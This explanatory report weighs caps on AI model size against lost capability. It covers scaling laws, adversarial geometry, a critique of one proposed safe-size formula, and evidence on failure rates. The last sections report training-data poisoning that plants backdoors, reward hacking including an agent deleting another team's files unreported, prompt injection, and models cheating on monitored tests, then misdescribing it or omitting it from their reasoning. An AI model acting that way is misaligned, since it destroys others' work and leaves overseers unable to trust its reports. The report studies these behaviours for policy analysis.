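# Limiting the complexity of AI models for safety: what it would cost in capability, and who would decide

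## What a limit on model complexity is, and why anyone proposes one

A limit on model complexity is a rule against building or using an artificial intelligence (AI) model above a stated size. "Complexity" here covers any measure of size, such as the number of adjustable values in the model or the amount of computation used to train it. The main argument for a limit is that larger models behave unacceptably on more of the inputs they could receive, so a society that wants to keep failures below some bound has to keep its models small. The main objection is that larger models have tended to be more useful, so a limit would mean giving up some capability.

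No law in force caps the size of a model, but by the end of 2026 stopping some models had become almost politically realistic. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills in the United States Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. In late November 2026 the chief scientist of OpenAI, which trains some of the most capable models, proposed that developers agree on a level of training they would not exceed for now.

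### Building a language model

The models at issue are mostly language models, which take in text and produce text. Each is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing nodes with connections of varying strength from one layer to the next. The strengths of those connections are the model's parameters, or weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets them. It runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error.

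The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean a vast amount of text from across the internet. They then pretrain the model on that text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

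Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report. Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. A cap on parameters would therefore restrict developers differently from a cap on compute.

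To see how well pretraining has gone, developers test the model on text that they held out of its training. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The pretraining loss is the average, over all T positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(actual token | preceding tokens)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Loss, also called log-perplexity, gets so much attention because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that training a compressor produces intelligence, and that most other techniques in the field only harness it.

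A second stage, post-training, turns this raw predictor into something people can use. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good outputs and penalized for bad ones. The reward may come from people's judgments, or from an automatic check where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. Pretraining loss doesn't measure any of this learning, so two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in capability, meaning what they can do in tests and in use.

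### Why larger models have tended to be more capable

Researchers have found that a model's performance improves predictably, as a power law, with training compute, the amount of data and the number of parameters, a relation they call a scaling law (*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, 2026). In a power law, each doubling of a resource brings roughly the same proportional improvement. Beyond predicting text, larger models also score higher on mathematics and code generation, as *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes in reviewing earlier work.

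That paper also offers an explanation. A language model has to represent tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and perhaps millions of concepts, in internal states of only a few thousand dimensions. It does this by superposition, which means storing many features in overlapping directions that interfere with one another. If the directions spread out evenly in a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. In a simplified model, the loss then falls as 1/m too. Language models with public weights came close to this, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 where the theory predicts 1. However, a review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), finds that the supporting measurements, which come from the output end of the network, do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of it. The regularity is thus much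 better established than the reason for it, and nobody can yet use the theory to predict what a model of the next size will be able to do.

Size has also become a less complete guide to capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining, while gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. So-called reasoning systems use that extra computation to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

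The shift shows up in broad measures of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for placing many tests on a single scale, so that old and new models can be compared even if they never took the same test. On one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier progress sped up by about 90% in April 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. A limit on size would restrict only one of several sources of capability.

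### Failing near many inputs and failing often

"How much a model fails" can mean two things, and people who argue for a limit often switch between them. Failure density is the share of possible inputs at or near which a model behaves unacceptably. Failure rate is the share of actual uses, or of test runs, in which it does so. A model can have a high failure density and a very low failure rate.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in a 500-dimensional space and had radii of 1 and 1.3, with half the points on each. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for mistakes by starting from a random point and moving along the sphere in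 whatever direction increased the network's error. From a typical point on the inner sphere, they found a misclassified point only 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The failure rate on random points was too low to measure, but most points had a mistake within about 0.2 of them, so the failure density was high if "near" means within that distance.

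High-dimensional geometry makes this possible, since a region can have almost no volume and still lie close to nearly everything. For this task Gilmer and colleagues proved a ceiling on how far away the mistakes can be. If the network is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 500 and one mistake in a hundred, the formula gives 0.10. With one mistake in ten million it gives 0.23. Cutting the failure rate a hundred-thousand-fold only about doubles the room around a typical input. The result holds for spheres, however, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, judges that it probably does not explain by itself the errors that attackers find in practical systems. Real data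 may have structure that spheres lack.

The gap between density and rate appears in real classifiers, whatever causes it. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell pairs of objects apart in small photographs, such as aeroplanes and cats. For the typical pair, the network classified 95.8% of test images correctly, yet for about 90% of the images the researchers could compute a tiny change that produced an error. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these vulnerable images, up to twice the size of the smallest harmful change they had found. Only 0.17% of the images were misclassified even once. When the random changes were up to ten times as large, about 41% were.

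A failure rate therefore depends on how the inputs are chosen. Ordinary customers, random noise and an attacker will produce very different rates in the same model. For a system that trusted staff use on routine work, the rate in routine work may be all that matters. Density matters more where strangers can probe the system repeatedly, because it indicates how far they have to search to find a failure. Random testing is a poor way to measure density, as the photographs show. Density is also harder to define for language models because text has no natural measure of distance. Anyone who uses the term has to specify what counts as near, which could mean one altered word or a paraphrase.

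### The choice that frames the subject

Jasper Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argued that safety guarantees for highly capable AI run into mathematical barriers, leaving only three options. Three months later, Yao's *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) restated the choice in terms of a model's size, or complexity C, defined as its number of parameters or neurons. In that paper, two tolerances, ε and δ, set how strict the safety guarantee is, and that strictness determines a maximum safe complexity, C₀.

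Developers can limit capability by keeping C below C₀. They can build above C₀, accept a failure density close to 1, and rely on testing and monitoring where proof is out of reach. Or they can give up guarantees of this kind and look for a different idea of safety. The earlier paper suggests systems whose structure constrains their behavior from the start, and the later one discusses learning to operate safely around a system that nobody fully controls. Yao gives no fourth option for a model above C₀, and offers proofs that every useful model is above it.

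The guarantee concerns the density of failures. Yao acknowledges that most of the predicted failures stay latent because random inputs rarely trigger them, though hostile or unfamiliar inputs can do so easily. A reader could accept all the mathematics and still tolerate dense failures because the failure rate in use is low enough.

Others want a limit for reasons unrelated to this geometry. Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist, expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity on his company's test data enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.7, and says he does not know what they will be. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's behavior, including reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to keep getting worse. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until the ability to understand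 and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

Limits on model complexity are being proposed now partly because of recent data on pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He welcomed shared measures but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

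Yao's limit would be permanent because it follows from the nature of large networks, while Pachocki's would be lifted once oversight tools catch up. Evidence against one argument may not weaken the other.

### Limits and reporting thresholds

Most of the size thresholds that governments have set so far are reporting thresholds rather than limits. Developers can still legally build models above them but take on duties such as testing or disclosure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says these thresholds are meant to identify potentially dangerous models in advance, using training compute as a proxy for capability, so that regulators can ask for evaluations, reports and incident monitoring. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats them as an "initial filter". It says that training compute is relatively easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk, and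 that closer evidence should determine what a developer must do.

A threshold and a limit should be set at different levels. A threshold has to catch the models worth examining, so it can reasonably be set at or just above the frontier, the level of the most capable models of the day. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations when they wrote. The European Union's threshold covered models at the frontier, while the American one at the time covered only models beyond it. A limit has to be set where the danger begins, regardless of where the frontier is. Setting a limit too low is also a worse mistake than setting a threshold too low, because it denies everyone a harmless model instead of just adding paperwork.

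Public debate blurs the distinction between a threshold and a cutoff. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) calls the same number a "threshold" in its headline and a "safety cutoff" in its first sentence. (FLOPs are the arithmetic operations used to train a model.) A reader who takes "cutoff" literally will think someone proposed banning every model above that number, which leading models already exceed a hundredfold by the article's own figures. The complaint the article reports is about costs to smaller developers.

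A threshold still works as a limit, whatever the statute calls it, if developers must prove that any model above it is safe and none of them can. Yao's argument implies that no useful model could be proved safe. The wording of the duty can therefore matter as much as where the threshold is set.

### What anyone setting a limit has to answer

The first question is whether mathematics can establish a safe size, such as C₀, and if not, whether larger models fail more often in practice. If they do, someone must still decide how much failure is tolerable, and for which uses, before setting a limit. The rule also needs a quantity that inspectors can measure and developers cannot easily get around. Whatever the quantity, people will want to know what the limited models could no longer do for them.

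Slowing research might provide the same safety with less loss of capability. Existing laws and bills show which requirements legislators have been willing to attach to a size threshold, and proposals for a worldwide ceiling raise the problem of developers moving to a country without one. Someone must also have the authority to set the limit and change it later, and it is far from obvious whether that should be the developers, a national regulator or an international body.

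## Whether mathematics gives a maximum safe size

If a theorem established the largest safe size for a model, a legislature could write that number into law. Yao proposes such a number, C₀, but the derivation contains errors that anyone can check with a calculator. Sounder theorems show that how close failures lie to ordinary inputs depends mainly on the number of dimensions in the data. A related result implies that a model can be too small to behave steadily.

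### How Yao arrives at C₀

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* is about types of network that can imitate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough neurons (the processing nodes). Almost every kind of network in use can do this. Yao relies on a property called (ε, δ)-safety but never defines it. It most naturally means that a model is safe at an input if no disturbance of that input smaller than δ changes the output by more than ε. On that reading, the failure density ρ is the share of inputs at which the model is not safe.

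The main argument concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs, outputs zero if the total is negative, and passes the total on unchanged if it is positive. Each neuron in the first layer therefore splits the space of inputs along a flat boundary, with the neuron off on one side and on at the other. Neurons in later layers add boundaries that bend where they meet earlier ones. Yao treats these boundaries as the places where catastrophes happen. The more neurons a network has, the smaller the chance that a ball of radius δ around a random input misses every boundary, and Yao has this chance fall exponentially with the network's complexity C:

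ρ ≥ 1 − exp(−αC / δ^(d−1)), with α = ln 2 / d!

Here d is the number of input dimensions, and d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d. As C grows, the exponential term vanishes and ρ approaches 1. To find the largest safe network, Yao fixes the highest acceptable ρ and solves for C, which for small ρ gives

C₀ ≈ ρ δ^(d−1) / α

Yao's example has two input dimensions, accepts failures on 1% of inputs (ρ = 0.01) and considers disturbances of δ = 0.001. These values give α ≈ 0.347 and C₀ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. Yao puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly 10^12 parameters and concludes that it exceeds the safe size by a factor of about 10^17. In the final step, Yao asserts that the least complexity a useful model needs, C_min, always exceeds C₀.

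### Why the formula fails

C counts neurons or parameters, so a limit of 0.000028 forbids every network, even one with a single neuron that always outputs zero. Yao takes this as evidence that no non-trivial network is safe. A mistake in the formula is a more likely explanation, because Yao derived it for networks of unlimited size and then used it to calculate a limit smaller than one neuron.

One mistake is that ρ rises towards 1 as δ shrinks, because δ^(d−1) is in the denominator. This would make tiny disturbances more dangerous than large ones, but a smaller ball around an input crosses fewer boundaries, and a ball of radius zero almost never touches one. Elsewhere in the same paper, Yao contradicts this result by stating a bound for ReLU networks in which the density correctly falls as δ shrinks.

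The ReLU bound also has a problem, which is that Yao's example doesn't match it. In two dimensions, the bound multiplies the number of neurons by (δ/R)² and the number of pairs of neurons by δ/R, where R is the radius of the input region. The example swaps the two powers. For 100 neurons, δ = 0.01 and R = 1, it gives a failure density of 43%, using constants that Yao does not state. For the same network, the formula behind C₀ gives practically 100%.

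The formula for C₀ doesn't contain ε, so the safe size would be the same whether a failure meant a change in the tenth decimal place or a complete reversal of the output.

Yao also reuses the two-dimensional C₀ for GPT-4 and for ResNet-152, an image classifier, although neither takes two-dimensional inputs. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for ResNet-152, has 150,528 dimensions. With d set to that number and ρ and δ unchanged, the formula gives a maximum safe size of around 10^262,000 parameters, because d! grows faster than δ^(d−1) shrinks. The formula, which rules out even a single neuron in two dimensions, would therefore allow any image classifier that anyone could build.

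### The example reworked

The two-dimensional case is simple enough to do properly. Picture a disc of radius 1 with N random lines across it, one for each first-layer neuron. The points within δ of a line form a strip 2δ wide. The part of a random line that lies inside the disc has an average length of π/2, so the strip has an area of about πδ, out of π for the whole disc. Each line therefore accounts for a share δ of the disc. As long as the strips rarely overlap, N lines account for

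ρ ≈ Nδ

With ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this allows about ten neurons, some 350,000 times Yao's figure. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises the limit to a hundred neurons, whereas in Yao's formula the same change divides the limit by ten.

Measurements on trained networks are consistent with this. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained ReLU networks on 784-dimensional images of handwritten digits and measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest boundary. Throughout training, the typical distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons in all layers. The distance from a typical input to the nearest boundary therefore shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of neurons.

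Even so, ten neurons is not a safety limit, because the calculation counts boundaries and doesn't measure how often the network fails. A ReLU's output is zero at its boundary from either side, so crossing the boundary changes the slope of the network's response without making it jump, and that change of slope has no necessary connection to harm. A ReLU network that separates points inside a circle from points outside has to approximate the circle with straight pieces, and with more pieces it can get fewer points wrong. A model with no ReLUs has no such boundaries but can still be wrong on half its inputs.

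Hanin and Rolnick use the distance to a boundary only as a rough lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. The network responds linearly between boundaries, so it is unlikely to classify two inputs in the same region differently. Past the boundary, the classification may or may not change.

Yao also appeals to the number of these regions, whose maximum can grow exponentially with a network's depth. One known construction produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth using only 3n + 4 neurons, but Hanin and Rolnick found that slight random changes to its parameters destroy much of the pattern. In a flat slice through the input space of a trained network with 192 neurons, they found on the order of 40,000 regions, while the simplest upper bound is 2^192, or about 6 × 10^57.

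Hanin and Rolnick's *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, the average number of regions grows no faster than N^d, however deep the network. This bound is still enormous when d is large, but it is far below exponential growth in N. Training barely changed the count, even on random data that the network could only memorize.

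### Singularities, real tasks and the least useful size

Some networks use smooth neurons, which have no such boundaries. For these, Yao uses a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney. According to Yao, almost every smooth function is dense with singularities, so a network large enough to approximate almost any function will almost certainly be full of them.

Whitney's theorem describes which singularities a typical smooth map has. For a map from one plane to another, they are folds, which lie along curves like the crease in a folded sheet of paper, and cusps, which are isolated points. Curves and points cover no area, so singularities can be typical of smooth maps without being dense. The output also does not jump at a singularity. At a fold, a small change in the input along one direction has less effect than usual. Yao's step from random functions to trained networks is also weak,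 because training does not pick a function at random.

Yao's third line of argument starts from adversarial examples, which researchers have found in many kinds of network. Yao takes them as proof that real-world tasks are unstable and that a model must copy this instability to do them well. But a person looking at an adversarially altered photograph of a cat still sees a cat. The network's answer changes although the correct answer does not, so the instability is in the network.

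Yao adds that a trained network's output responds much more strongly to parameter changes in some directions than in others. As measured by the Fisher information matrix, the strongest response can be a million to a hundred million times the weakest. But people who use a model change its inputs, not its parameters, and Yao asserts without a derivation that sensitivity to one brings sensitivity to the other.

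Yao never calculates C_min and offers only the reasonable idea that a model needs room for the information its task demands, so a model of English must be large. Even one parameter is more than the C₀ of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the gap between C_min and C₀ comes entirely from the faulty formula.

### Closeness to an error depends on dimension

Yao's proof does not hold, but dense failures do occur on the concentric spheres. Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper bound there on the distance to the nearest mistake, and that bound does not depend on the size of the model.

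For a given error rate, a model of any size keeps its mistakes as far as possible from other points by gathering them in a single cap around one pole of the sphere. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever pole one chooses. A cap holding 1% of the surface therefore reaches almost to the equator and comes close to nearly every point.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 real networks to compare with the theory, using three designs and five amounts of training data. The simplest design had about half a million parameters, and the largest had 29 million, in eight layers. All three came close to the theoretical curve, so at a given error rate, the nearest mistake was about equally far away for each design.

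With 100 dimensions, the average distance was about 0.7, nearly four times the figure for 500. Below 100, the search found no mistakes, though some may still exist.

A cap on parameters would not reduce the number of pixels in a photograph, and on this task it could do harm. For spheres in 2,000 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues used a network half the size that a perfect solution requires. Its estimated error rate on the outer sphere was one in a billion, but a network that small cannot eliminate its mistakes. In 500 dimensions, a network with enough neurons and enough data found a perfect solution that left no adversarial examples.

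Nearby mistakes are therefore common on the spheres but avoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to avoid them, using the distances between data points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. A classifier based on these distances makes almost no errors, even under attack and with a modest amount of training data. Matching it with standard networks and training methods is very difficult.

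Real images leave more room for improvement than the spheres do. Gilmer and colleagues trained a conventional network on handwritten digits, and it had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest mistake. They then constructed an artificial set of mistakes that covered 1% of the digits but had an average distance of 6.59. Geometry alone evidently does not force mistakes to lie as close as they do in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* also points out that human perception does not follow these mathematical distances exactly, so a mathematically close mistake may not look close to a person.

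*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers a different geometric explanation, which also traces the problem to the shape of the data. Natural data may occupy a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible inputs, so an attacker would have many directions in which to move an input off the surface. A model can classify points on the surface well and still misclassify points just off it. The paper also proves that some classifiers are robust if the training data cover the surface densely enough.

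### Why a steady model may have to be large

Another theorem sets a minimum size where Yao looked for a maximum. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured a model's steadiness by its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that produced it. A low constant means that small disturbances have small effects. They considered a model with p parameters and n training examples in d dimensions, whose labels contain some random noise. If the model fits the examples so closely that it fits part of the noise as well, then, up to logarithmic factors,

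Lipschitz constant ≥ a constant × √(nd / p)

A model with about as many parameters as examples can fit the data, but the bound on its Lipschitz constant is of order √d, where d is the dimension of the data. Bringing the bound down to order 1 takes about nd parameters, where n is the number of examples. Each fourfold increase in the number of parameters halves the bound.

The proof starts from the fact that, in high dimensions, a function with a modest Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. The chance that any one such function matches n random labels is therefore tiny, at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

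Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments in which other researchers trained networks on 60,000 handwritten digits to withstand small disturbances. Accuracy under disturbance jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law suggests between 1 million and 10 million parameters, assuming the digits have an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of the full 784. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning suggests 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative".

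The law shows only that a steady model with enough parameters can exist, and training may not find it. Developers can avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training before the model starts to fit noise. Distilling a large model into a small one doesn't avoid it, because almost the same bound applies to the small one.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proved a weaker bound, of order √(n/p), for data of any distribution in a bounded space. It also showed that when the number of examples is more than exponential in the dimension, there are data that no steady function can fit, however many parameters it has. Later work has extended such laws to the loss functions common in classification, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

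The implications for language models are less clear. A model that sees most of its training text only about once has little chance to fit the noise in it, and the law does not cover such a model. But for a classifier that does fit its training data closely, a low cap on parameters would rule out the steadiest versions.

### What the difficulty of verification implies

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao asked whether anyone could check that a model is safe. According to Yao's theorem, this check is coNP-complete in the worst case. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that is quick to check, which here would be a single unsafe input. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Unless P = NP, which few experts believe, no method can solve every case of such a problem in time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size.

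The proof turns a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables into a model. The model behaves safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem, and the argument is correct up to this point.

Yao then extends the result to models that may fail occasionally, but only if the tolerated failure rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, the rate of a model that fails on exactly one input. Yao expects society to tolerate at most one failure in a billion. The proof covers that standard only when m is 29 or less, and such a model has at most 537 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all.

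Two of the paper's other claims are weaker. To show that no alignment method can make checking easy, Yao ties a model's unsafe behavior to a secret cryptographic key and concludes that finding the behavior would require breaking the cryptography. But the model misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so ten random tries would expose it with 99.9% probability.

Yao also claims that safe models have "measure zero", meaning that a random choice of parameters would never produce one. But in Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. The proof does not account for the fact that a model that is safe by some margin stays safe when its parameters change slightly.

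The theorem about verification does bear on one of Yao's three options, which is to limit models to a size at which people can still check them. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) studies whether any input within stated limits can lead a network to an output within stated limits. If the output limits describe harmful outputs, a "yes" means that the network can fail. The paper repairs flaws in earlier proofs that this problem is NP-complete and shows that it is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so checking can be hard in the worst case even for models that are not large.

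They also found that the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound. Once each neuron is set to on or off, the network is linear, and a computer can check it quickly. Ten neurons have at most 1,024 on-off combinations, but a hundred can have up to about 10^30, too many to try one by one. A cap that guaranteed this method could check every combination would have to be in the tens of neurons.

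However, worst cases are not typical. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest among tools that try to prove a stated property of a particular network or find an input that violates it. One typical property is that no disturbance below a certain size changes the classification of a given image. The tools had at most six hours for each of 25 sets of problems. They earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, which discouraged guessing.

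The leading tool computes bounds on what each layer can output and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. Such tools are ordinary algorithms, so they are also a counterexample to a corollary in Yao's later paper, where Yao argues that anything able to verify networks must be a universal approximator and therefore unsafe itself.

Verification tools are still limited, and Kaulen and colleagues call the verification of neural networks "an open problem". One team in the contest uses a method that handles larger networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. A size limit could make sense for a network that controls a machine, because engineers can write the forbidden outputs as inequalities and a smaller network is easier to check against them. Nobody has a comparable description of every harmful reply a language model could give, and making the model smaller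 would not provide one.

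## Whether larger models fail more often in practice

No theorem gives a maximum safe size, so the case for a limit has to rest on how models of different sizes behave. In experiments that vary little besides size, larger models make fewer errors on ordinary tasks, and comparisons of recent models show no sign that the most capable ones misbehave most often. But a more capable model can do more damage when it fails, and the evidence on this point supports the case for limits.

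### Rate, severity and volume

The harm to expect from a model over a year depends on how many tasks people give it, how often it fails and how bad the average failure is:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × harm per failure

A better model usually has a lower failure rate, but it also tempts people to give it more tasks, and more important ones.

Suppose a retailer uses a small model to draft replies to customers, and staff read each draft before sending it. The retailer then buys a larger model that fails a tenth as often. Because this model works so well, the retailer also lets it issue refunds and change accounts without anyone checking.

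| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 4 million |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failures per year | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Average harm per failure | $20 | $500 |
| Expected harm per year | $200,000 | $2 million |

Expected harm rises tenfold even though the failure rate falls tenfold. The number of failures also falls, so a regulator who counted only failures would see an improvement.

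If the retailer had used the larger model only for the original million drafts, the expected harm would have dropped to $20,000. The extra harm comes from what the retailer let the model do, and a rule about permitted uses could prevent it without limiting model size. Limiting size makes sense mainly if companies are likely to break such rules once a model is good enough to make doing so profitable.

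### Experiments that vary size

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of size is to compare models that share a design. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* with Qwen3, a family of language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They asked each model the same multiple-choice questions at least 30 times and sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, a rough guide to difficulty. Larger models did better at every level of difficulty, and performance improved fastest with size on the hardest questions.

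The researchers mainly wanted to know what kind of error remains as models improve. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent pull towards a particular wrong answer, while variance is scatter between attempts. A model that answers B all thirty times when the answer is C has only bias. If it picks a different option almost every time, its error is mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of total error "error-incoherence". This share fell on easy questions as models grew larger, but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

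This result concerns the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount, so a larger model can still be less erratic than a smaller one. Suppose the larger model reduces total error from 40 units to 20, while the share from variance rises from 50% to 60%. The variance then falls from 20 units to 12.

Task length predicted inconsistency better than model size did. Models made less consistent errors on questions that took longer reasoning, and the relationship was nearly the same at every Qwen3 size. Three commercial models showed the same pattern, including on software tasks that required a series of actions. Questions that take longer reasoning are usually harder, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with above-median reasoning length were much less consistent than the shorter ones, but about equally accurate. A cap on parameters would probably not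 reduce this inconsistency, but a limit on how long a model works without a check might.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of increasing size to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the target, and their bias (consistent error) shrank faster than their variance (inconsistent error). This means that as size increased, the models improved faster at identifying what to aim for than at pursuing it steadily.

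In some settings, scattered errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones. When the researchers averaged several attempts by one model, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. But averaging can't undo a payment that an agent, a model that takes actions with software tools, has already sent. Consistent errors may be more common in practice than these tests suggest, because nearly all of the tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, such as passing tests when developers want working software.

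These experiments used ordinary questions, so they do not measure failure density. Attacks are a harder test. *Poisoning* means planting malicious documents in a model's training text, often to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that the attacker can trigger later. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the text, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents compromised each model to a similar degree, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

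An attacker's effort depends on how many documents must be planted, so in this range larger models are as hard to poison as smaller ones, and a size cap would not have helped. Larger training sets may give attackers more places to plant their 250 documents, but the problem would then be the amount of unvetted text, which a developer could reduce without shrinking the model.

### Comparisons between companies

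Few experiments vary size alone, and none of those above used models near the frontier. Most evidence about the leading models comes from tests that compare products. The widest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it.

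OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This difference can't be attributed to size, because the two companies also use different training data, rewards and methods of correcting bad behavior. Developers of closed models generally do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't rank the models by size. Google has used the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models, so the worst score probably did not come from the largest model in the test.

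Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. These estimates are very uncertain (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but they are hard to reconcile with a general rule that more capable models cheat more.

The ranking also changes with the type of failure. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The same models cheated more than OpenAI's. If size determined how often a model fails, the ranking would probably be more similar from test to test.

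The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked directly at whether more capable models cheat more often. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, five models attempted hacking exercises with set rules, and an automated monitor checked for attempts to break those rules. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. Every model sometimes cheated, but the more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, have a substantial effect.

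Five models are too few to exclude a moderate trend. The monitor also counts only the cheating it detects. When AISI asked the models about their attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. If more capable models are better at hiding what they do, the true rate of cheating could be rising even if the detected rate is flat.

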